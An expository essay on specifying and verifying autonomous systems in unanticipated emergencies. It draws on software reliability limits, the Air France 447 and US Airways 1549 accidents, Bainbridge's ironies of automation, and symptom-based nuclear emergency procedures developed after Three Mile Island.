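# Specifying and verifying autonomous behaviour in rare, unanticipated emergencies

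## Routine automation, autonomy and rare emergencies

Software flies airliners, guides spacecraft, shuts down nuclear reactors and drives taxis. Nearly all of this work is routine, and engineers have good methods for specifying routine behaviour and verifying that a system delivers it. Occasionally, a system encounters an emergency for which nobody wrote a rule. It is then much less clear what the correct behaviour is, how anyone could have verified it in advance, what part a person should play, or how to account for the system's decision afterwards.

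Two cockpit tasks show the difference between routine automation and handling a rare emergency. An autopilot holding altitude compares the measured height with the selected one ten or more times a second and moves the controls to reduce the gap. Its designers foresaw the inputs, and people agree on what counts as success. A pilot whose engines have all stopped has to choose where to put the aircraft down. No manual lists the options, the choice depends on height, wind and what lies below, and the pilot may have only minutes to make it.

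Holding altitude is *automation*, in which a machine carries out a task by fixed rules in conditions its designers foresaw. The roboticists Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, also use the autopilot as their example. They point out that people are comfortable certifying such systems because engineers can test them against all the anticipated inputs, or at least a representative set. A machine that chose the landing site would need *autonomy*, which means making and acting on its own decisions without human supervision, including in conditions its designers did not foresee. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, emphasise the absence of supervision, while Hager and colleagues emphasise unforeseen conditions, where explicit rules for every situation cannot exist.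 A system can work without supervision and still rarely face unforeseen conditions, as a robot vacuum cleaner does.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. *Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof, exhaustive search or testing. *Validation* means showing that the specification itself requires the right behaviour. Fisher and colleagues imagine an automated air traffic controller that is required to keep the airspace free of conflicts. A system that grounded every aircraft would meet that requirement and pass verification. The mistake is in the requirement, which should also have stated how much traffic must get through. The engineless landing poses an earlier problem, because there is no specification to verify a system against.

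The driverless-car industry has a vocabulary for the edge of the foreseen. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system's makers designed it to work, such as certain roads, weather and hours of the day. *Fallback* is what the system does when it can no longer carry on its normal task. The standards definition in Standardland's *fallback* entry has two triggers, leaving the ODD and a failure in the driving system, and it covers a response by a person as well as one by the machine. The usual goal is a *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state to which an automated vehicle brings itself when a trip cannot or should not continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives the term legal force in much the same sense, and an amendment of March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing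 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the definition alone. The word "minimal" is generous, since, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out, a car that halts in a live traffic lane because it has lost its sensors may still qualify. (Drafters at the UN may be having second thoughts too: a proposed amendment on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* page replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".)

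In its assurance guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe inside its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition. If the vehicle does not recognise an emergency, it will not start either fallback. Road vehicles can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

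### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues sort the decisions of an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer is fast feedback control, such as an autopilot. The rules layer holds explicit statements of required behaviour, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer holds more abstract guidance, such as airmanship, the general good judgement of a competent pilot. These principles often have an order of priority, and they are for situations so unusual that no rule covers them or following the rule would be wrong. Fisher and colleagues call the scheme a framework rather than an architecture because a designer need not build the software in three matching parts.

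In one of their cases, a drone is going to crash, and a geofence (a software boundary it must not cross) surrounds a nearby unpopulated area. If the drone obeys the geofence, it will come down among people. It should tell air traffic control that it will cross the boundary, and then cross it. The reactions layer can fly either path equally well, but the rules layer forbids the better one. Choosing the better path requires something like a ranking that puts the safety of people on the ground above obeying boundaries.

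Writing down a ranking is probably easier than applying it. The system also has to recognise that it is in a situation where the ranking applies and then work out what to do, and Fisher and colleagues list both as open questions for anyone drawing up requirements. A principles layer could also recommend something illegal. When they wrote, German law did not let a driver break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. They are more hopeful about verification, because engineers who write the upper layers as a *rational agent*, a decision program built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, can prove things about why it chooses an action as well as what it does.

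Until recently, nobody had to write down the principles layer because a human operator supplied it. Fisher and colleagues observe that the requirements for a conventional aircraft or car under-specify the human operator's behaviour. The designers assume that any trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, and no document spells out what that involves. For example, pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and they can tell that a noise or vibration is bad even if they have never met it before. They also want to survive the flight, although licensing does not test for this.

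When software replaces the pilot, the software's specification lacks all of this. Fisher and colleagues suggest recovering it from the way authorities license people, by identifying what examiners test and then what they take for granted, and finding an equivalent check for each item. Finding equivalents is not straightforward. A written exam works on humans because their memory is limited and they have to reason their way to some of the answers, but a program could store the whole syllabus and be unable to apply any of it.

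Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) describe the same gap from the regulators' perspective in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of expert workshops. They argue that certifying an airliner or a nuclear plant is hard but feasible because the authorities can tightly restrict the operating environment and leave exceptional situations to humans. Without humans to handle those situations, it is unclear even how to establish the specification that a certifier would check.

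### Three assumptions and three kinds of surprise

Certification, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with the regulations, often rests on assumptions that Fisher and colleagues set out:

1. The set of potential hazards and failures is finite.
2. Engineers can identify all of them beforehand.
3. The set does not change over the lifetime of the system.

If all three assumptions hold, the remaining work is laborious but clear: engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, and reduce the risks that are too high. In an open environment, the second assumption is doubtful. A component that keeps learning in service undermines the third, because the developers are unsure of the system's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. Topcu and colleagues conclude that the old sequence of designing, verifying and deploying has to become a loop, in which engineers verify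 provisionally and keep re-checking their assumptions while the system is in use.

"Unanticipated" covers several different situations, and the assumptions fail differently in each. Some emergencies are merely rare. The loss of all engines, for example, is a known event that engineers can analyse and crews can rehearse. All three assumptions may hold for it, but there is little evidence about how the system performs when it really happens.

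Other emergencies are new combinations of known events, such as a blizzard, a broken driveshaft, or a collision with a deer that destroys a car's sensors. A designer may have a sound response to each event but none to two of them together, particularly if one response relies on equipment that the other event has disabled. The list of combinations is finite, as the first assumption requires, but it grows very quickly. A hundred known events make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, without counting differences in order or timing. Identifying every combination beforehand is possible in principle but infeasible by hand.

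Some events fall outside the designers' model altogether. For example, a driverless car's software might sort whatever is on the road into vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and debris. A light aircraft making an emergency landing on the motorway is none of these. Checking within the model cannot reveal this case, because the model has no way to represent it. The second assumption then fails outright, and nobody finds out until the event occurs.

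In European law, the European Commission instead distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), failure scenarios (something in the vehicle breaks) and critical scenarios, which include "edge-cases" of exceptionally low probability. This is a sensible way to organise a test programme, but it groups rare scenarios together with unimagined ones. The manufacturer must document its selection of scenarios from each class, and it cannot select a scenario that nobody has thought of.

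### Why testing does not settle the matter

Verification is easier when everyone knows about the hazard and nobody will alter the system. Even then the numbers are bad, as Butler and Finelli calculated at NASA's Langley Research Center in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Software does not wear out, but a flawed program can still have a failure rate because its surroundings send it random inputs, and one occasionally triggers the flaw. If each input has the same small chance $p$ of doing so, and $K$ inputs arrive per hour, the chance of running for $t$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^{Kt}$. For small $p$ this is very nearly $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda = Kp$ is the failure rate per hour.

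The traditional target for life-critical systems is a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours. Take one failure in a billion hours, $\lambda = 10^{-9}$. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a failure-free test has to last so long that any worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing it:

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05, \qquad t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours.}$$

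The required test time, which follows from Butler and Finelli's exponential model, is about 340,000 years. Running copies in parallel divides the time, but 10,000 copies would still need 34 years, and any change to the code would restart the test. Butler and Finelli's own example uses a stricter target, a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, and runs the test until one failure appears. The expected wait is 1,141,550 years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They add that budgets for fault-tolerant systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

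Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement may not be a practical way to reach a reliability target. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to about 0.0008 after six. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 removals, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about another 340,000 years on average.

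Redundancy adds less reliability than a simple calculation suggests, because separately written versions of a program may not fail independently. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of them should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts, presumably because programmers make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Multiplying the probabilities of two rare events can likewise underestimate the chance that they happen together, since a storm that blinds a sensor may well also cut the radio link.

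Not everyone is so pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can defensibly quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in all cases. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.32 years.

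The exception for infrequent inputs is hard to apply to unanticipated emergencies, even though they are rare. Simulation helps with known events, but the tester needs realistic emergencies to feed in, and nobody can write the ones that lie outside the model. Someone also has to judge whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli count as part of the burden of testing. For the engineless landing, nobody has the specification needed to make that judgement.

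Real emergencies do arrive with their realism included, so one can count those instead of hours. Suppose that a fleet has met one kind of emergency 20 times and never failed. If the true chance of failure in each is $q$, a clean run of 20 has probability $(1-q)^{20}$, which drops to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

So the failure rate could still be about 14%, because a system that failed roughly one such emergency in seven would produce the same clean record one time in twenty. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 emergencies without a failure. If this kind of emergency occurs once in ten million hours, that takes 3 billion hours. This is the same total as before, because 1% of one in ten million is one in a billion.

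All this assumes that past emergencies are a fair sample of future ones. The record gives no bound for a kind of emergency the fleet has never encountered, however many uneventful hours it has logged. Topcu and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because nobody can deploy these systems at scale without proper assurance, but completing that assurance requires deploying them at scale.

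### Four questions for each case

Operating hours alone cannot establish that a system is safe, so engineers use other kinds of evidence. *Model checking* automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a stated property. It covers rare states as well as common ones, but only if the model includes them. In *runtime assurance*, a simple, trusted monitor watches an untrusted main controller and replaces it with a verified fallback before the system crosses a safety limit. Some operators also use *remote assistance*, in which people at a distance respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for guidance without continuously steering it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole arrangement is acceptably safe for a stated use.

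How far specification and verification can go depends on the emergency, so this section asks the same four questions of every case. Who or what decided? Had anyone specified a particular manoeuvre, a rule or an order of priorities beforehand, or only that a professional would cope? What had anyone verified, and against which model of the world? What could investigators explain afterwards?

Explaining why an automated vehicle acted as it did takes more than recorded driving data. The UN's new rules on automated driving require each vehicle to have a data storage system (UN News, 2026), which can record speed, steering and braking. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have had the wrong limit stored for that road, or its software may have worked out that speeding up briefly was the only way to avoid a crash. The recorded speeds could be identical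 in both cases.

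## Handing control back to people: Air France 447 and US Airways 1549

The oldest way to deal with an emergency that nobody wrote a rule for is to keep a person on board to handle it. In 2009, two Airbus crews had to handle such emergencies less than five months apart. The crew of US Airways 1549 landed on a river with almost no thrust, and everyone survived. The crew of Air France 447 crashed a flyable aircraft less than five minutes after the emergency began, and all 228 people on board died.

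### Air France 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Nearly four hours later it was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night and in cloud. The captain had left to rest at about 2:00 (all times here are UTC), and two co-pilots were in charge of the cockpit. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders that had lain on the seabed for 23 months.

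An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, and ice crystals probably blocked them, a problem that usually clears within a minute or two. The flight computers no longer received consistent speed readings, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control.

The aircraft's handling changed at almost the same moment. In *normal law*, the usual mode of the flight controls, the software prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft. (A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.) Without consistent airspeed readings, the controls switched to *alternate law*, which has a stall warning but no stall protection. In roll, the stick now moved the control surfaces directly instead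 of commanding a rate of roll. In cruise, only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack separate normal flight from the stall warning.

The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to set a known nose attitude and thrust, fly level, and then work out which sensors are wrong. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls rolled the aircraft from side to side with large inputs and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. Both pilots noticed that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. The second co-pilot saw the climb and asked several times for a descent, but the flying co-pilot made only partial corrections. By 2:10:36 the second co-pilot's speed display was working again.

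At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which had already sounded briefly, began again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at nearly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and its angle of attack soon passed 40 degrees.

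The stall warning then stopped because the measured speeds had all fallen below 60 knots. Its designers had disabled it below that speed to avoid false alarms, since the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. Anyone relying on the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall.

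The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Neither co-pilot referred to the stall warning, and the crew never identified the stall.

The cockpit's displays and alerts are part of the explanation. Several computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they displayed only the consequences, in a rapid series of messages. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have made the pilot flying worry about going too fast. An alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared, and at one point its guidance was to climb at 1,400 feet a minute.

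How much each of these mattered is uncertain. The recorder did not store the crossbars' position or the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying, and nobody survived to be interviewed. The BEA could explain almost all of the aircraft's movements, but it could only suggest possible reasons for the pilot's persistent nose-up inputs, including stress, a fixation on roll, and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

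To check whether this was simply a bad crew, the BEA compared the statements of crews from 17 similar events. Those crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many who heard the stall warning thought it inconsistent with the situation. Airbus, Air France and the authorities had regarded the risk as under control because a procedure existed and earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths. Crews could usually cope with this failure, but not in the way the safety argument assumed. Boeing later made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

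Air France 447's pitot probes are an example of verification succeeding even though validation failed. They met requirements stricter than the certification standard, but the standard did not represent the conditions that aircraft encounter at high altitude.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 climbing out of LaGuardia airport in New York hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Each engine ingested at least two birds and lost almost all its thrust. The captain took the controls about 12 seconds after the strike and called for the double engine failure checklist five seconds later (US NTSB, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, 2010).

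Airbus had reasonably written that checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, since airliners spend most of their time high up. It was three pages long and began with attempts to restart the engines, ideally at 300 knots, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. Nothing in the cockpit showed how badly the birds had damaged the engines, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, which no pilot could have done. The crew never reached the pages on ditching.

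About ten seconds after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines cannot. The checklist placed this step after a failed restart and two 30-second waits, and the crew never got that far. According to the NTSB, starting it early kept the flight controls in normal law, with the stall protection that Flight 447 later lost.

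On the main decision, where to land, the checklist had a single line telling the crew to determine the most appropriate place for a forced landing or ditching. It did not rank runways, rivers and fields, or give a rule for weighing passengers against people on the ground. This is the under-specification that Fisher and colleagues describe. The captain later explained how he made the choice. Before committing to a runway, he needed to be sure he could reach it, line up, touch down gently enough to survive and stop on it. Turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", since an aircraft that fell short would have had nowhere else to go. A direct return also meant gliding over Manhattan. He judged Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, too far away, and the river long, wide and smooth enough to land on.

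The aircraft touched down on the Hudson at 15:30:43, about three and a half minutes after the strike. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries.

### Could they have reached a runway?

In April 2009, the NTSB tested whether Flight 1549 could have returned to an airport, using an engineering simulator at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The simulator reproduced the wind, the temperature, the aircraft's weight and its flight path up to the loss of thrust. Pilots attempted 20 returns from a point shortly before the bird strike, and the investigators discarded five for bad data or simulator faults. Eight of the remaining 15 runs ended in a successful landing after an immediate turn: two of six to LaGuardia's runway 22, five of seven to its runway 13, and one of two to Teterboro.

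The pilots in these trials had a full briefing, knew the engines would fail and turned at once. A real crew first has to notice what has happened, work out how much thrust is left and choose a destination. To allow for this, the investigators flew one return to runway 13 with a 35-second delay, and the attempt failed.

A single run is weak evidence, especially when almost half of the immediate returns also failed, but the checklist's glide figures support its result. A gliding aircraft loses 1,600 feet per minute and covers about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height, so a 35-second delay loses about 930 feet, a third of the height at which the birds struck, and more than two miles of range. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival. Even a captain who knew the trial results would have had to choose between ditching and attempting a return over a city with roughly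 even odds of success, which worsened as he deliberated.

These trials also show that the correct action depended on how quickly the decision-maker could act. A program that detected the thrust loss and turned within a second might have been right to head for runway 13, but the captain was right not to, because he was 35 seconds further into the descent. A specification that named the best landing site without giving a time would therefore have been wrong for one of them.

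### The part the automation played

The aircraft's software also contributed to the landing. The captain thought he was holding a safe speed, but the aircraft was slower than he intended for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below the lowest normally selectable speed in the last 200 feet. Ground-proximity alerts had priority over the audible low-speed warning and probably suppressed it. The software's stall protection was active from 150 feet down, and it kept the aircraft from stalling when the captain pulled the stick all the way back in the last 50 feet.

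The protection also damped his commands as he tried to raise the nose to cushion the touchdown, although the wing could still have taken about 3.5 degrees more angle of attack. The aircraft came down at 12.5 feet per second, hard enough to damage the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the difficulty partly to the low airspeed and found that Airbus's training did not mention the damping. The protection was probably still worth having, since a stall at 50 feet would have been much worse.

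The structural calculations used to certify the aircraft for ditching assumed a very shallow touchdown, but nobody had checked whether pilots could achieve one without engine power. Investigators tried for a descent angle of half a degree in 12 usable simulator runs. Eleven runs ended at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, a range that includes Flight 1549's 3.4. Only an Airbus test pilot came closer to the target, using a special technique of skimming fast above the water.

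### Bainbridge's ironies

Both flights are usually interpreted using *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about process plants but includes some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators every task they could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones. The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

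Her argument has several separable steps:

- Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may no longer be an expert at controlling.
- Knowledge of how to handle a process also fades, because people build and keep it by acting and seeing the results.
- Good decisions need a current picture of the process, which takes time to assemble. Bainbridge noted that operators at manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
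- People cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Attention starts to fail after about half an hour.
- The takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than usual, not less.

It follows that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, since its operators get the least practice.

Flight 447 fits most of this very well. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the stall was coming. The captain fits the point about the current picture. He had almost 11,000 hours of experience and was out of the cockpit for the first minute and a half of the emergency. On his return he faced a falling aircraft, contradictory alarms and two colleagues who could not tell him what had happened, and he never worked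 it out. (A remote assistant who answers a call from a stuck driverless car also has to start without having watched the events that led up to it.)

Air France 447 is in one respect a poor example, because the task the autopilot handed over was not too hard for a machine. Holding attitude and thrust for a minute is one of the easiest things a pilot can do, and a simple program could have done it too. The emergency became difficult because of what the pilots did in its first few seconds. Airbus's designers arguably had the aircraft turn off more automation than the fault required.

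Flight 1549 looks at first like a counterexample. The crew had no training for losing both engines at low altitude. In the simulator the failure always came at 25,000 feet and an engine always restarted, so nobody practised the landing. Yet they handled it superbly. Several things were in their favour, though. They were two minutes into a flight instead of nearly four hours, so they already had the current picture. The failure was obvious. The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, but he had just finished his training on it, and he credited this with letting him find the right checklist at once. That is some support for Bainbridge's point about practice, although 35,000 hours of flying between the two pilots must have helped. (Popular accounts often credit the captain's experience with gliders. The pilot flying Flight 447 also held a glider licence.)

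The most important difference is probably which job each crew received. In terms of Fisher and colleagues' three layers, the crew of Flight 1549 took over the principles while the software kept helping with the reactions. The crew of Flight 447 had to take over the reactions, without the usual protection, before they could get to anything else. Two flights cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest that "handing back control" covers two very different things, and that people are much better suited to taking over the principles than the reactions.

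### Would training and better displays be enough?

One could naturally reply to Bainbridge that these faults can be fixed. Both sets of investigators mostly took this view in their recommendations. The NTSB asked for a low-altitude checklist, simulator training on it, and engines that can indicate to the crew whether a restart is possible. The BEA asked for stall practice at high altitude, a dedicated message when the computers detect a problem such as conflicting speeds, a visual stall warning, and a review of the 60-knot cut-off. Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed that same summer. One clear message, "airspeed unreliable, hold attitude and thrust", might have saved Flight 447.

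Such a message works because people now know about the failure. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. Displays have a similar limit, because a new alert competes with the others for the crew's attention. Both cockpits in 2009 had many alarms, and in one of them the alarms appear to have blocked the warning that the captain needed.

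Experiments suggest that airline pilots respond less well to emergencies they have trained for when those emergencies surprise them. Casner, Geven and Williams, in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), gave pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), likewise found that pilots had more trouble applying a learned stall recovery when the stall surprised them.

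*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, a follow-up by Landman and colleagues (2018), found that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in a surprise test than pilots whose practice was predictable. So it seems possible to some extent to train pilots for surprise in general, as the BEA recommended. However, the test still involved a problem that the experimenters had been able to imagine.

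### How well people take over

Bainbridge's claim that skills fade also needs some refinement. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control handling had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised, but their cognitive skills had not. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. If this holds generally, extra hours of hand-flying will not restore the skills pilots most need in an unanticipated emergency.

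Most measurements of how quickly people take back control come from cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no urgency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. A system designed around the median will give slower drivers too little time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent or when they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when they are holding a device such as a phone. Real emergencies are urgent, but few drivers will have practised a takeover just beforehand.

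These takeover times mostly measure when a person starts to steer or brake, which is a poor guide to when they understand what is happening. The pilot of Flight 447 announced that he had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, so his takeover was excellent by the usual measure.

Meanwhile, airlines and manufacturers have been interested in having fewer pilots available to take over. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots would board a long flight, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and of single-pilot flight, and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew flight would be as safe as flight with two pilots at the controls. Their concerns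 included a lone pilot becoming incapacitated or falling asleep, the loss of cross-checking by a second pilot, grogginess after waking, and toilet breaks.

Better automation might address some of these concerns, and pilots have already chosen to leave Garmin's Autoland, an emergency landing system, engaged instead of taking back control. But Flight 447 went wrong during cruise, with two pilots awake and a third nearby. The second co-pilot, whose seat would have been empty under the proposed arrangement, at least noticed the climb and asked for a descent.

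## Emergency procedures that need no diagnosis: nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The checklist on Flight 1549 did not fit the circumstances, but the crew knew what had failed. Thirty years earlier, the operators at Three Mile Island faced a harder problem because their procedures depended on identifying the accident, and they misidentified it. The nuclear industry responded by writing procedures that work without a diagnosis.

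### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically. Within seconds a relief valve opened, as designed, to let off pressure. It should have closed about ten seconds later but stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room had gone out, which showed only that the power used to open the valve was off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of what the system holds.

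No gauge showed whether water still covered the core, so the operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank with steam at the top that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The stuck valve let that steam out and water surged in to replace it, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps were adding water, and the operators feared the pumps would fill the pressurizer completely. They therefore cut back the flow, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

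Part of the core melted. The small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience. They reduced the cooling instead, which made sense given what they believed.

The procedures of the time were organised by event, so a crew had to work out what had happened before following the instructions for it. In a loss of coolant, they expected the pressure and the pressurizer level to fall together. The encyclopaedia article *Three Mile Island accident* notes that neither the training nor the procedures covered one rising while the other fell. A crew that misidentifies the event may follow every later step correctly and still do harm. Two simultaneous events may have no procedure, and there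 are far too many combinations to write one for each.

One remedy is to make diagnosis easier. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* gives poor instruments and inadequate training as root causes, and both can be improved. Some early work also continued to plan for specific events. In *NUREG-0578 2.1.9.c Transient and Accident Analysis*, Hitchler, Sharp and colleagues (1980) at the reactor maker Westinghouse used event trees to review the emergency instructions against the accidents the plants were designed for. These diagrams branch according to whether each safety system works or fails. They can reveal gaps in the instructions only for events that somebody has included.

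### Six functions in order of priority

By 1983 the utilities that owned Westinghouse reactors had guidelines for *symptom-based procedures*, which start from the plant's condition instead of the cause of the trouble. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) explains how one plant in Alabama put them into practice.

Radioactive material has to pass three physical barriers to reach the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the sealed system that holds the reactor's cooling water, and the containment building. A great many events can threaten these barriers, but only a few physical processes keep them intact. Farley's engineers listed six *critical safety functions*, in this order:

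1. **Subcriticality:** the nuclear chain reaction stays shut down.
2. **Core cooling:** enough water reaches the fuel to carry its heat away.
3. **Heat sink:** the steam generators, where the reactor's water gives up its heat to a separate water circuit, have enough water on their side.
4. **Integrity:** the reactor vessel is not at risk of cracking because it has become too cold for the pressure inside it.
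5. **Containment:** the building can still hold in whatever escapes from the reactor.
6. **Inventory:** the amount of water in the reactor system is within its normal limits.

The order follows the barriers outwards from the core, as a Westinghouse summary also explains. Subcriticality comes first because the emergency cooling cannot keep up with a continuing chain reaction. It can remove only *decay heat*, the few percent of full power that fuel still produces after shutdown. Inventory comes last because it covers cases where the amount of water is abnormal but still enough to cool the core.

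For each function, operators work through a *status tree*, a short series of yes-or-no checks that compare instrument readings with fixed limits. Every path ends in a colour. Green means the function is satisfied, yellow that it is not fully satisfied, orange that it is under severe challenge, and red that it is in jeopardy. Every ending except green also directs operators to a procedure for restoring the function.

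The operators check the trees in order. If they reach a red, they stop what they are doing and start its procedure. If they reach an orange, they finish checking the other trees and, if none is red, deal with the highest-ranked orange. For a yellow, they may decide whether to interrupt their other work. Colour takes precedence over position in the list, so a red for containment comes before an orange for core cooling.

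Six trees with at most four colours each give at most $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations. Whenever any tree is red or orange, the rules select a single procedure to follow next. People can check a scheme of this size by hand, which they could not do for every sequence of failures. The choice of procedure is also easy to explain afterwards, because it depends on only a handful of readings.

Farley also kept its event-based procedures. A crew that knows which pipe has broken can isolate it, but the status trees do not identify the broken pipe. The trees are for accidents with several failures, or for a crew that has misdiagnosed the accident.

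### An emergency that nobody has identified

Suppose a reactor has just shut down, dozens of alarms are sounding, and the crew cannot tell why. They first check subcriticality. Nuclear power is below 5% and still falling at the normal rate, so the subcriticality tree ends in green.

For core cooling, they read the thermocouples, which measure the temperature of the water leaving the core. The reading is 600°F, well below the 1,200°F that would mean red. At the current pressure the water would boil at about 650°F, so it is 50 degrees short of boiling. This margin is called *subcooling*. Farley's tree requires more than 23 degrees of it, so core cooling is green too.

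The heat sink tree begins with the water level in the steam generators. At least one should read above 6% on the narrow-range gauge, but all of them read 3%. The next check is whether the pumps are supplying more than 377 gallons a minute in total. The meter shows 150. This path ends in red, and the crew turns to procedure H.1, for loss of the heat sink.

The crew can act without knowing whether a pump has failed, a pipe has burst or somebody has left a valve shut. They try to restore the flow of water to the steam generators, and if they cannot, they switch to another way of removing heat, such as *bleed and feed*, in which they release hot water from the reactor and pump in cold. If the level had still been 3% but the flow had been 400 gallons a minute, the tree would not have ended in red, because the level could be expected to recover.

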